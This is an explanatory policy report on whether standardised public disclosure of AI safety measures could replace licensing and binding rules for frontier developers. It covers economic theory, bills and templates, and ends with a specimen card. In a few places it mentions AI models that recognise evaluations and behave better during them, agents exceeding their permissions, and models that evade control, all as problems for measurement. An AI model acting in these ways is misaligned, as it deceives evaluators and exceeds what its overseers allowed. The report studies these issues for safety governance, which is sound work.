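# Public disclosure of comparable AI safety measures as an alternative to regulating frontier developers

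## What the proposal says and who makes it

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws define them by computing power, revenue or spending. A government worried about these models can set binding safety rules for what developers must do or achieve, such as holding a licence, getting approval before release or meeting a minimum standard. It can also require disclosure, which means developers must publish information but can decide for themselves how safe to be.

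The proposal is that disclosure could replace licences and detailed safety rules. Every frontier developer would publish the same safety measures in the same format, so that a hospital choosing between two models, or a pension fund choosing between two developers, could compare the figures and choose the safer one. The developer with the worse figures would lose sales or pay more for capital, which would give it a reason to improve that does not depend on a regulator. Economists call this kind of pressure from customers, investors, lenders or insurers market discipline. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes the hopeful version, in which developers that reduce risk attract capital, get better terms and win more contracts, until their competitors copy them.

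The figures would appear on an AI card, a short fact sheet in a standard format that reports the same safety measures for every model or developer.

### From model cards to AI cards

The card format is older than today's frontier models. In 2019, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al.) proposed that developers attach a short structured document to each trained model, describing its performance and intended use. Makers of large general-purpose models later adopted the "system card". *system cards go hard*, a post on the blog of the software vendor Promptfoo, tentatively names OpenAI's 2022 image generator DALL-E 2 as the first model to have one. Meta researchers had used the term earlier. The post says OpenAI began publishing system cards regularly with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic followed.

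A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a document that a developer writes in its own format about a model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually at release. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, describes such cards as a best practice for transparency. They have also swollen. Workroom Productions (2026), a site for software testers, counted six pages of assessment in the card for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 and more than 200 pages in the card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Few purchasing managers will read 200 pages, and those who do will struggle to set them against a rival's. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, found laboratories publishing system cards, model cards, preparedness reports and safety-framework documents. (A safety framework is a developer's published account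 of how it identifies severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold.)

An AI card, by contrast, would be short, and no single developer would choose its contents. It needs comparable measures, meaning figures that every developer obtains by the same test under the same conditions. But keeping the card short limits how much context it can include. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a structured format for the background, design choices and justifications behind an evaluation, on the ground that readers need this context to interpret the result.

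Advocates often compare disclosure of AI safety measures with nutrition labels on food. In *Disclosure Dilemmas*, an essay published by Harvard's Ash Center, Mary Graham reports that US senators suggested a "nutritional label" for AI systems in hearings in 2023. She compares the idea with safety ratings on new-car stickers and the financial reports of public companies. The nutrition-label analogy is somewhat generous, because AI safety lacks the kind of agreed measurement methods that food chemists have for salt.

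The phrase "AI card" has no agreed meaning. *AI Cards* (2024) uses it to mean an information sheet on one particular use of an AI system, covering its technical specification, context, risks and legal compliance, and inspired by the European Union's AI Act. *Towards an AI Accountability Policy* (2023), by Grabowicz, Perello and Zick of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, is closer to the market argument. The three researchers want a public registry in which every AI system used for consequential decisions has an AI card with the results of a standard audit, perhaps as a percentile against rival systems, so that developers compete on accountability. They oppose mandatory licences for developing AI because licences would mainly keep out small developers, academics and open-source programmers. A later revision of their paper suggests that comparable measures might even work better than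 "wholesale regulation", which is what supporters call binding safety rules.

Their worked example concerns hiring software, not frontier models. Three systems screen applicants with similar accuracy, but one produces a much larger gap between demographic groups. An employer who reads the cards can avoid that system. The example depends on law as well as the market. Under US anti-discrimination law, a worker can answer an employer's defense of business necessity by pointing to an alternative practice that meets the same need with less disparity, and the worker could learn from the cards that such an alternative exists. Without that law, the employer would have much less reason to avoid biased software, because it harms applicants rather than the employer who buys it.

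### Three choices that people run together

Someone who says they favour transparency has said rather little, because the word covers three separate choices.

Disclosure can be voluntary or required. Voluntary schemes rest on the hope that silence looks bad. Economic theory describes a process called unraveling, in which all but the worst firms disclose their quality because buyers assume the worst of those that stay silent. A legal duty to disclose doesn't depend on buyers making that inference.

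Disclosures can be free-form or comparable. If a law requires every developer to publish a safety framework but lets each company write its own, readers may be unable to rank them. Tim O'Reilly (2023) draws a comparison with financial reporting in *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*, arguing that nobody could regulate companies if each reported its finances in a different way.

Finally, the developer can report its own figures with or without independent verification, in which a body it does not control examines its claims or practices. O'Reilly uses US financial reporting as his model because it takes the demanding option on all three choices: an independent board writes the accounting standards, a regulator requires public companies to follow them, and outside auditors attest to the results. The system card began at the other extreme, as a voluntary document that used the developer's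 own format and largely covered the developer's own tests.

### What has to hold for the proposal to work

Between a published card and a safer world lie six links, and the proposal needs all of them.

1. The card measures something that matters. A model's release date is easy to compare and tells a buyer nothing about whether the model would help someone build a weapon.
2. The figures are comparable. Grabowicz and colleagues concede that researchers and manufacturers do not necessarily agree on how to measure safety.
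3. The figures are true. Developers can tune a system to a test once the test is public, and the revised version of the same paper adds that some models can recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour during it.
4. Customers or investors act on them. Busy consumers, Graham observes, may have no real choice, or may lack the time or interest to switch.
5. The developer responds. Graham doubts this too, since a company may lack the capacity or the interest to lower the risk. It might also answer bad figures with a discount.
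6. The response reduces the harms at stake. A hospital will press for a model that does not leak patient records. It has far less reason to press for a model that a stranger cannot use to attack a power grid. That harm is an externality, meaning that it falls on people who are neither buyers nor owners of the product.

Weakness accumulates along such a chain. If each link held four times in five, independently of the others, the whole would hold about one time in four. (The numbers are only an illustration, and the links do affect one another: investors who cared about the figures would also pay auditors to check them.)

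Binding rules depend on some of the same conditions as disclosure. A regulator who sets a maximum failure rate still needs a meaningful measure and accurate figures, but doesn't need customers and investors to care about safety, because legal penalties give developers a reason to comply. Bad safety tests are therefore a problem for both approaches, while evidence that buyers ignore safety counts mainly against disclosure.

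### Who makes the case

Matt Perault comes closest to wanting disclosure in place of rules. He writes for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in startups, and he aims to protect startups. In *AI Model Facts*, he proposes requiring developers of base models, the general models on which other companies build, to publish a brief fact sheet, while leaving any further disclosure voluntary. He objects to wider mandates partly because penalties for inaccurate or incomplete disclosures make compliance expensive, and a startup may not have a single lawyer. His other objection is constitutional. He argues that US courts accept compelled commercial disclosure mainly when the information is factual and uncontroversial and disclosing it is not unduly burdensome, and he expects a duty to predict future safety risks to fail that test.

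His card still fits the market argument poorly. The suggested fields are product facts, such as supported languages, and scores on established benchmarks, but he reserves none for safety tests. He does hope developers will compete to publish more, and he cites Anthropic's safety framework as something others might imitate.

An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, proposes voluntary ratings modeled on American film ratings. Its author wants them instead of a patchwork of conflicting state rules, and expects the market to discipline unreliable firms "without the need for blunt prohibitions". But the author also calls the ratings a complement to regulation and relies on state attorneys general to pursue companies that falsify them.

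O'Reilly, a technology publisher, thinks regulation should begin with disclosure. Developers would report the metrics they already use to manage their systems, and regulators would later turn the best practices into requirements. He accepts that some dangers, such as the irreversible spread of small models that run on a laptop, may need rules sooner. In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) propose disclosure aimed at investors. They would bring large private developers into the reporting system that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs for public companies, and require companies to report serious AI incidents. They concede that "no disclosure regime will fix every AI risk".

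Tomei and colleagues argue that insurers, auditors, large purchasers and investors need standard disclosure to price risk. They place these market mechanisms alongside regulation and explicitly do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (Huang, Brooks and Mace, 2024) proposes voluntary, plain-language cards for lawmakers, with standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The cards are meant to help Congress and others write better AI legislation.

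Graham supports comparable public information but expects it to take years or decades to work. The US securities laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first standardise company reports, and they left out railroads and banks. Congress strengthened them after successive crises, and by then accountants, auditors and rating agencies had an interest in preserving the system. She uses this history to warn against expecting quick results from AI transparency.

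The more concrete schemes differ on every one of the three choices:

| Scheme | Voluntary or required | Comparable content | Who checks | Relation to other rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perault | Required for base models | Common fields, flexible format | No checker proposed | Replaces wider disclosure mandates |
| ProMarket | Voluntary | Common rating categories | Independent raters; attorneys general pursue fraud | Replaces conflicting state rules, keeps consumer law |
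| Grabowicz and colleagues | Registration required above minimal risk; certificates voluntary | Standard measures for each type of use | Developer, automated tests, outside auditors on evidence of wrongdoing | Replaces licences to develop AI, adds a federal office |
| O'Reilly | Required | Yes, like accounting standards | Outside auditors | Starting point for later rules |
| Strauss and O'Reilly | Required | Common triggers for incident reports | SEC, through enforcement | Extends securities law |

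None of these writers claims that buyers and investors will contain catastrophic risks by themselves. The strong form of the proposal, which replaces regulation with an AI card, combines one writer's short format with comparable audits proposed by others. Most of the writers it draws on would still give a regulator some role.

The proposal's opponents think disclosure is no longer enough. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that it was time to go beyond transparency to binding regulation. Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, reports that he wants mandatory testing and a government power to block or reverse the release of models that fail. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article from October 2026, calls for licensing and objects to a company warning investors of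 catastrophe and then selling them shares before any public authority can stop deployment. Dean Ball, who helped to draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that a licensing body would concentrate too much power and that laissez-faire is unlikely to work. He wants private organisations to do much of the work of verifying safety claims.

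### The law at the end of 2026

In late November 2026 the United States had state disclosure laws, a voluntary federal accord and no federal statute on frontier AI safety. Jonathan Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes several bipartisan bills in Congress that would require independent audits, incident reports or evaluations before deployment. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September, relies on the companies' own safeguards. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, though each company writes its own framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, Connecticut has passed legislation on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, and Illinois will add annual independent compliance audits from 2028.

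## Why disclosure should make firms safer: the economic argument

The economic case for publishing safety figures starts with how markets work when buyers cannot judge quality. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) analyses markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers know only the average. Its main example is used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car. A buyer who cannot tell a good car from a lemon offers the same price for both. That price is too low for some owners of good cars, so they keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars still for sale. Buyers then offer less, and more owners keep their cars.

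Autor (2004), in the MIT lecture notes *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, illustrates the process with numbers. Suppose a good used car is worth $2,000 to a buyer and $1,600 to its owner, while a lemon is worth $1,000 and $800. If 40% of the cars are lemons, a car picked at random is worth $1,600 to a buyer, which is just enough to persuade the owners of good cars to sell. If half are lemons, a random car is worth only $1,500 and the owners of good cars won't sell, even though buyers would pay their price if they could recognise a good car.

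The outcome is worse in Akerlof's own model, where nobody trades at all. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does. At any price *p*, owners sell only if their cars are worth *p* or less to them. The average car on offer is then worth *p*/2 to its owner and three-quarters of *p* to a buyer, so buyers refuse to pay *p*.

When buyers undervalue a model's safety, its frontier developer is more likely to stop paying for safety than to withdraw the model. Suppose five developers' models offer a user safety worth $0, $25, $50, $75 and $100, but users cannot tell them apart. Users will pay each developer the average, $50, for safety. If one developer then makes its model $25 safer, it gains nothing unless users somehow learn that the average has risen. If they do, they pay every developer $5 more, so the developer that did the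 work gains $5 and its four rivals gain $20 between them.

Akerlof discussed several institutions that reduce the problem, including guarantees, licences such as those for doctors, and brand names, which let a disappointed customer retaliate by not buying again. He also thought government intervention could sometimes leave everyone better off. So the lemons problem alone is no reason to prefer an AI card to a licence, and supporters of disclosure need a second result to justify that preference.

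### Why silence should look bad

That result is called unraveling, and economists usually trace it to two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. It is easiest to see with the same five developers, if each can now prove how safe its model is.

If all five stay silent, users value each at $50. The $100 developer does better by publishing, so it publishes. The four silent developers are now worth $37.50 on average, so the $75 developer publishes too. That leaves $0, $25 and $50, which average $25, so the $50 developer publishes. The remaining two average $12.50, so the $25 developer publishes. Users can work out that the only silent developer is the one whose safety is worth nothing, so publishing would make no difference to it.

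Users now know how safe each model is, and no regulator had to force developers to act. Each developer also keeps the full value of any safety improvement, because a model whose safety becomes worth $25 more to users earns $25 more. Autor describes the result as roughly the inverse of the lemons problem, in which bad cars lower the price of good ones because sellers cannot prove quality. When sellers can prove quality, the better products reduce what the worse ones can sell for.

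Four assumptions carry the argument:

- Disclosure is truthful, so the $25 developer cannot publish a card that claims $100.
- Disclosure is free.
- Buyers know that the developer has the information.
- Buyers distrust silence.

The third assumption is weaker for AI than for cars. Someone who has driven a car for a year knows whether it breaks down. A developer may have no reliable idea how its model would behave if a skilled attacker used it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. A buyer who sees no figure for cyberattacks may reasonably think the developer doesn't have one.

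The argument also implicitly assumes that buyers agree on what counts as better. They would agree that a model should leak fewer patient records, but they might disagree about whether it should refuse more requests, since some customers will see caution and others a product that does not work. If buyers disagree about whether a high figure is good, they cannot tell whether an undisclosed figure is likely to be high or low.

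### When publishing is expensive or buyers are trusting

Suppose that publishing a card costs each developer $15. The developers at $100, $75 and $50 still publish, since they keep $85, $60 and $35, which is more than silence would earn them at each step. The $25 developer would keep only $10. By staying silent alongside the $0 developer it gets $12.50, so it stays silent. (The outcome depends partly on what buyers expect. If they assumed from the start that any silent developer was the worst one, silence would earn nothing and the $25 developer would publish to keep its $10.)

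Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 developed the formal theory of costly disclosure. Autor teaches the idea with paintings that buyers value at 1.5 times what their owners do, where an appraisal costs $5,000. An owner who values her painting at $8,000 could have it appraised and sell it for $12,000, but the fee would leave her with $7,000, so she keeps it. No one who values their painting at less than $10,000 pays for an appraisal, and buyers won't buy the unappraised paintings, for the reason Akerlof gave.

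A developer would have to pay for the tests and might give away trade secrets. Tomei and colleagues think it can limit what it gives away. They point to drug companies, which tell investors about trial methods and regulatory milestones while protecting their formulas. They worry more about small firms, and cite research in which a 200% rise in compliance costs moves a startup's operating margin from 13% to minus 7%. A small developer might therefore disclose nothing because it cannot afford the card, and buyers who assume the worst would punish it for being small. Tomei and colleagues want disclosure duties to vary with a company's size.

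Users may also fail to treat silence as a bad sign. If disclosure is again free, but users value every silent developer at $50 no matter who has already published, only the $100 and $75 developers gain by publishing a card. The $50 developer gains nothing, and the two below it would lose money. The three silent developers are worth $25 on average, but users pay $50 for each.

| Safety worth to a user | Free card, sceptical buyers | $15 card, sceptical buyers | Free card, naive buyers |
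|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Publishes | Publishes | Publishes |
| $75 | Publishes | Publishes | Publishes |
| $50 | Publishes | Publishes | Silent |
| $25 | Publishes | Silent | Silent |
| $0 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| What buyers pay a silent developer | $0 | $12.50 | $50 |

Real buyers would be a mixture of naive and sceptical, and a minority of naive ones can stop the process. Suppose silence earns a developer the average of what the two groups would pay, weighted by their numbers. If we work down from the top as before, the $25 developer stops publishing a free card once more than a third of buyers are naive. If the card costs $15, the $50 developer also stops publishing once the naive share passes 40%.

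### Do people distrust silence?

Jin, Luca and Martin tested the prediction in the laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In a simple game, a sender with private information decided whether to reveal it, and a receiver then acted on the disclosure or silence. If unraveling worked, senders would reveal nearly everything, because receivers would treat silence as bad news.

Jin and colleagues found that senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers' actions and stated beliefs suggest that many were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told. So senders who withheld bad news were, on the whole, responding sensibly to how receivers behaved.

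A laboratory game differs greatly from a hospital's purchase of an AI model. In some respects the game is an easier test, since the receiver has one missing fact to think about and the buyer has dozens. In another respect it may be too harsh. Jin and colleagues found the lack of scepticism when receivers got no repeated feedback, whereas a professional buyer who evaluates models every month might learn from experience what a missing figure usually means. Such learning is plausible for frequent, visible failures but much less so for rare disasters, because a buyer could ignore missing figures for years without seeing a reason to regret it.

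### Required cards and a common format

If disclosure were free and every buyer were sceptical of developers that didn't publish, a legal duty to publish would add nothing, because only the worst developer would stay silent and buyers could identify it. The case for a duty therefore depends on how these assumptions fail.

With a $15 card and sceptical buyers, a duty to disclose would reduce the $25 developer's return from $12.50 to $10 and the $0 developer's from $12.50 to a loss of $15. The industry would spend $75 on cards instead of $45. In return, the least safe developers would also be rewarded for improving. Under the voluntary scheme, a $0 developer that raised its safety to $25 could stay silent and look the same to buyers as before, which is Akerlof's problem again among the firms that stay silent after unraveling. Under a duty, the same improvement would earn it $25.

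A duty to disclose does more when buyers are naive, because it takes away the $50 they would have paid the worst developer if it had stayed silent. It does not help if buyers read the disclosed figure and don't care about it.

Neither approach works well without a common format, because buyers can distrust a developer for withholding a result only if they notice that it is missing. A developer that has tested its model for cyberattacks, weapons and deception could publish the two flattering results in a document of its own design and leave out the third, and nothing in the document would show the omission. A standard card has a row for each measure, so a missing result leaves a visible blank. If every developer must also run the same tests, none can excuse a blank by saying that it never ran the test.

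Tomei and colleagues draw a similar lesson from environmental, social and governance (ESG) investing, where inconsistent metrics have made companies hard to compare and encouraged superficial compliance. They want standard AI disclosures partly to prevent similar "safety washing". A column on VoxEU, an economics site, concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". A card with blanks where a company has disclosed nothing is a fairly easy way to do this.

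Voluntary disclosure in AI does not look like unraveling. Bommasani and colleagues, writing for a working group requested by California's governor, still found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry in June 2025, after more than two years of regular system cards. The gaps they listed include pre-release testing and safety and security practices, which are much of what a safety card would cover. They recommended starting with publication requirements, under clear standards set by policymakers, and adding independent verification of firms' claims.

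This is evidence against relying on unraveling alone, though it doesn't show which assumption failed. Developers might have kept quiet to protect secrets, because they had no good measurements, or because they expected no customer to hold it against them. The remedy depends on the reason, since better tests would help a developer that lacks measurements but would do little to persuade one that has correctly judged that its customers don't mind.

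### Readers who have money at stake

So far the argument has considered only customers as readers of the card, and they may be too busy or trusting to check it closely. Tomei and colleagues extend the argument to readers whose job is to judge risk: insurers, auditors, large purchasers and investors. They do not discuss lenders separately, but a lender could use the same figures, since a developer bankrupted by a disaster cannot repay its loans.

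Insurers are the most promising of these readers, because they lose money if they are naive. An insurer can charge a riskier company more, exclude some losses or refuse to cover the company at all. It can also treat a blank on the card as the worst possible result. The developer would then get worse terms for leaving a result out, even if none of its customers had noticed. Tomei and colleagues give the example of commercial property, where rising premiums led owners to install new roofs and make other improvements that lowered the chance of a claim and helped them negotiate better rates. In cybersecurity, insurers reduce premiums for companies with good defences and turn away those with poor ones.

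Insurers also have a lemons problem, which Akerlof used to explain why Americans over 65 had such trouble buying medical insurance. When an insurer raises its premium, the healthiest customers leave and those most likely to claim remain. Comparable safety figures would let an insurer offer careful developers lower premiums before they drop their coverage.

Tomei and colleagues concede that AI is hard to insure. Insurers struggle to assess the weaknesses of opaque systems, and the law on who must pay for AI damage is uncertain. Insurance also works best when losses are independent, but many businesses build on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. For incidents that affect a whole society, Tomei and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, which pass the losses on to investors.

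A very large customer can go further than comparing cards and write a minimum safety level into its contracts. Tomei and colleagues cite the US military, which has an annual budget of $916 billion and strict rules for suppliers, and NASA's Apollo programme, whose demands for reliability pushed contractors to improve their technology. These examples illustrate purchasing power better than disclosure, because the supplier has to meet a standard that a government agency has written and can enforce. For a company that wants the contract, this is close to a binding rule, and as with regulation, the cost of complying can keep smaller competitors out.

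For investors, Tomei and colleagues offer a formula:

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

The risk-adjusted value of an investment is RAV = E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of that return (how widely it might vary) and λ is how strongly the investor dislikes uncertainty. If λ is 1, an AI investment with an expected return of $10 million and a standard deviation of $4 million is worth $6 million to the investor. If the investor concludes from a card that the standard deviation is only $2 million, the value rises to $8 million. A developer with good figures therefore has a reason to publish them.

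Silence is trickier. Tomei and colleagues let λ change with *I*, the gap between what the developer knows and what the investor knows:

λ(I) = λ₀e^(sI)

Here λ₀ is the investor's dislike of uncertainty when there is no gap, and *s* determines how the investor reacts to one. If *s* is positive, secrecy makes investors cautious. With *s* at 0.5 and a gap of 1, the $6 million investment falls to about $3.4 million. If *s* is negative, investors become overconfident when they know less. At minus 0.5 the same investment is worth about $7.6 million, so the secretive developer attracts money on better terms than the open one. Voluntary disclosure therefore depends on *s* being positive. Tomei and colleagues illustrate both cases without estimating which describes AI investors, although they do say that λ is low during periods of AI hype.

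Tomei and colleagues use BP as their case study of investor pressure. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the company lost 55% of its market value and paid $65 billion in cleanup costs and legal settlements, and they credit investors with forcing it to disclose more and improve its safety. This shows that shareholders can change a company after a disaster has become expensive. An AI card is supposed to make them act before a disaster, when their only warning is a published figure. BP's shareholders also had a financial stake in the harm to other people because the company had to pay for so much of it. In the formula, E(X) counts only the investor's own returns unless someone adds the harm to outsiders, so a developer that expects never to pay for that harm could publish an alarming card and still look like a good investment.

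## What a standard AI card would contain

Companies, legislators and researchers have proposed templates that could form the basis of an AI card. Of eight prominent templates, only two, both bills in the US Congress, would be likely to give a hospital, for example, a test result showing how well a model could attack a computer network. Neither bill specifies a test that every developer must run.

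### Templates for customers and product builders

AI Model Facts is the shortest. Perault proposes six fields: the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends), release date, supported languages, the location of the company's headquarters, links to the terms of service, and scores on standard benchmarks. The sheet is for people choosing or using a model, and some fields would help them. For example, someone who asks about a basketball final in June shouldn't expect a correct answer from a model whose training data ends in April. Perault's precedent is the public register of website names, where anyone can look up who registered a site and when.

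Twilio, a communications software company, already publishes *AI Nutrition Fact Labels*, which resemble the nutrition panel on food. They are for consumers and businesses that want to know what a product does with customer data. On the label for its Console Assistant, Twilio names the underlying model (OpenAI's GPT-4.1, through Microsoft's Azure), promises that customer data does not train it, and gives a retention period of 30 days. The only entry close to a safety measure is "Guardrails: Yes", with a note that they guard against misuse and hidden instructions that hijack the assistant, but a customer can't tell from a "yes" how often the guardrails fail.

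The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* is much longer, and developers do not have to publish it. Its readers are the EU's AI Office, national authorities, and companies that build products on the model. It covers the model's design, training data, computing power and energy use. Answers often have a recommended length, such as 20 words for the architecture and 400 for the training process. The form has no field for tests of dangerous capabilities or misuse.

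The form is part of a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a separate chapter on safety and security covers severe risks from the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must meet its transparency duties another way.

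*AI Cards* comes closer to a risk sheet, but each card covers one use of one system. A card's nine sections include the intended use, the people involved, the quality of the system and a risk profile. The risk profile gives the likelihood and severity of each kind of harm and the risk that remains after safeguards. The worked example is Proctify, an illustrative tool that watches students through a webcam during exams. Its developer finds that it is less accurate for students with darker skin and raises more false alarms about those who wear glasses.

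An exam board could use that card. A card for a frontier model would be harder to write, because the model has thousands of uses and the worst of them are unintended. *AI Cards* also leaves models and company processes to other documents. Its proposal for a second, machine-readable copy of every card would transfer more easily to frontier models. A buyer's software could then search hundreds of cards or flag a figure that has changed.

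### Templates that reach severe risks

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* (July 2025) would require large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a system card summarising its tests, results and safeguards. Developers would also have to certify that they had followed their safety framework. The proposal defines catastrophic risks as those from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from models that cause significant harm by acting against the intentions of their developers and users.

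Neither half of that definition covers a criminal who uses a model to break into a bank, which now looks like a serious gap. *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (Tauschek and Wong, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's first model rated Critical for cybersecurity. Anthropic's template also has no entry for incidents.

Representative Don Beyer and two colleagues introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094) in March. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would write the detailed rules. Developers would publish their models' results on public or industry-standard benchmarks and describe their models' precautions in twelve areas, including medical questions, elections, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. They would also describe how they monitor and respond to incidents, but would not have to disclose the incidents themselves. The bill exempts fully open-source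 models, which is a strange choice for a safety measure because anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports two opposite reactions to the bill. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill, expects it to start a race to the top on safety. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, thinks it is more about creating material for lawsuits. The list of fields gives Levine some support, because the first three concern training data, which is the subject of the copyright cases against AI companies.

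The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, is the most useful source for someone designing a card. Section 4 would require a report with every new frontier model. Some of the contents would be familiar to Perault, such as the release date and supported languages. The developer would also publish each assessment of catastrophic risk, its results, and the extent of any third-party involvement. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The harm must come through a weapon, a crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

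Each developer would carry out these assessments under its own safety framework, so two companies could report results from different tests under the same heading. The bill allows the Commerce Department to prescribe formats, and the department could use that power as a first step toward a standard card.

The bill is less useful to buyers on incidents. Developers would have to report a critical incident confidentially within 72 hours. Congress and the president would receive annual totals without company names, so a customer could not use them to tell which developer to avoid.

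Partnership on AI, a nonprofit group, wrote *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) as a draft for testing. It is mainly for investors and concerns companies rather than models. It covers who on the board oversees AI, whether executives' performance reviews reflect AI failures, and what percentage of revenue comes from high-risk uses such as defence or critical infrastructure. Each company chooses the metrics it reports. An investor might therefore learn a lot about a developer's management and still be unable to compare its models with a competitor's.

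| Template | Main readers | Severe risks | Incidents | Developer's own use of its models | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perault | Model users | None | None | None | None |
| Twilio | Product customers | Guardrails, yes or no | None | None | None |
| European Commission form | Regulators, product builders | None | None | None | None |
| *AI Cards* | Users, auditors, policymakers | Likelihood and severity for one use | None | None | Standards and certificates |
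| Anthropic | Public | Results of developer's own tests | None | None | None |
| H.R. 8094 | Public, FTC | Benchmarks and precautions | Procedures | None | Audit optional |
| FRONTIER Act | Public, Commerce Department | Results of developer's own tests | Confidential reports | Confidential quarterly summaries | Third-party role, annual audit |
| Partnership on AI | Investors | Company's account of its risks | Reporting process | Company's use of AI in general | Who audits and how often |

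### Why AI Model Facts leaves out safety

Perault wants a sheet that is useful to its readers, cheap enough for a startup and likely to survive a legal challenge. Those aims are reasonable, but they don't rule out a row on safety.

He is right that many people have no use for one. A model's score on a hacking test is of little use to someone who wants help with a wedding speech, but it is more useful to a bank that is about to give the model access to its systems. Perault's sheet includes the address of OpenAI's headquarters but omits Astra's Critical rating.

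Perault already limits the cost to startups by exempting those that only adapt somebody else's model, and a law can exempt other developers by size. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, requires a published safety framework only from developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. But it requires reports on individual models from anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, regardless of revenue or spending, so a startup that reached that scale would have to write one.

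The bill also partly addresses Perault's worry about penalties. It forbids developers from knowingly making inaccurate statements in these reports, and it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. But a developer that left out a required item could still face a fine of up to $1 million a day.

Perault's legal objection to forecasts applies less strongly to test results. "The model completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks" describes something that has already happened, while "the model is unlikely to cause a disaster" is a forecast. He accepts well-established benchmarks, so by his own standard a safety test could be added to the sheet once enough developers use it. Few safety tests would qualify yet, so it makes sense to start with a few rows rather than leave safety tests out.

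### A specimen card

A card for frontier developers could have ten rows, each giving a figure, how uncertain it is, and who checked it. Several rows would concern agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. One would concern model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

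| Row | What it measures | Unit | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tasks from a fixed set that the model completes with safeguards off | % of tasks | Written tasks may say little about laboratory work |
| Cyberattacks | Simulated networks that the model breaks into with safeguards off | % of networks | Real networks have defenders |
| Resistance to misuse | Time that expert testers need to find a reliable way past the safeguards | Hours | Depends on the testers' skill |
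| Wrongful refusals | Harmless requests that the model refuses | % of requests | People disagree about what is harmless |
| Unauthorised actions | Agent tasks in which the model exceeds its permissions | Number per 1,000 tasks | The model may recognise the test and behave better |
| Security of model weights | Strongest class of attacker that the company could keep out | Level on a common scale | One careless insider can defeat good defences |
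| Incidents | Serious incidents that the company found in the past year | Number, by severity | Companies that look harder find more |
| Time to disclosure | Delay between finding an incident and telling the public | Median days | Omits incidents that the company never disclosed |
| Internal use before release | Time the company used the model on sensitive work before finishing its safety tests | Days | Omits use after release |
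| Safety spending | Share of research spending that goes to safety | % | Companies define safety work differently |

Buyers need to read the two capability rows together with the row on misuse. A model that could help design a weapon but has strong safeguards may be safer to sell than a weaker model with none. This holds only while the weights are secure, because a thief doesn't have to get past the safeguards. Reading down the card therefore matters as much as reading across it, and a buyer who looks only at the capability rows will tend to reward developers whose models are merely less capable.

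The card reports resistance to misuse in hours of expert work because percentages can make a safeguard look stronger than it is. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Hours are closer to the effort an attacker would need, but they go out of date. Once somebody publishes a method, the next attacker needs only minutes. The row on wrongful refusals helps readers spot a developer that improves its misuse figure by making the model refuse almost everything.

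Rare failures need a lot of testing. An agent that commits no unauthorised action in 100 test tasks may seem perfect, but the result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as 3%. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 clean runs. The card should give the number of runs or a range, otherwise "0" after 100 runs and "0" after 3,000 will look the same. (The range covers only chance. Scores also change with the set-up of the test, such as the tools and time a model gets.)

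The incident row is the easiest to misread. Suppose one developer has 20 serious incidents in a year and finds 18 of them, while another has 40 and finds 10. The second looks safer on the card. A developer could also lower its figure by closing the team that looks for incidents. An outside estimate of how well each company detects incidents would help, although there is no way to count the incidents that no one detected.

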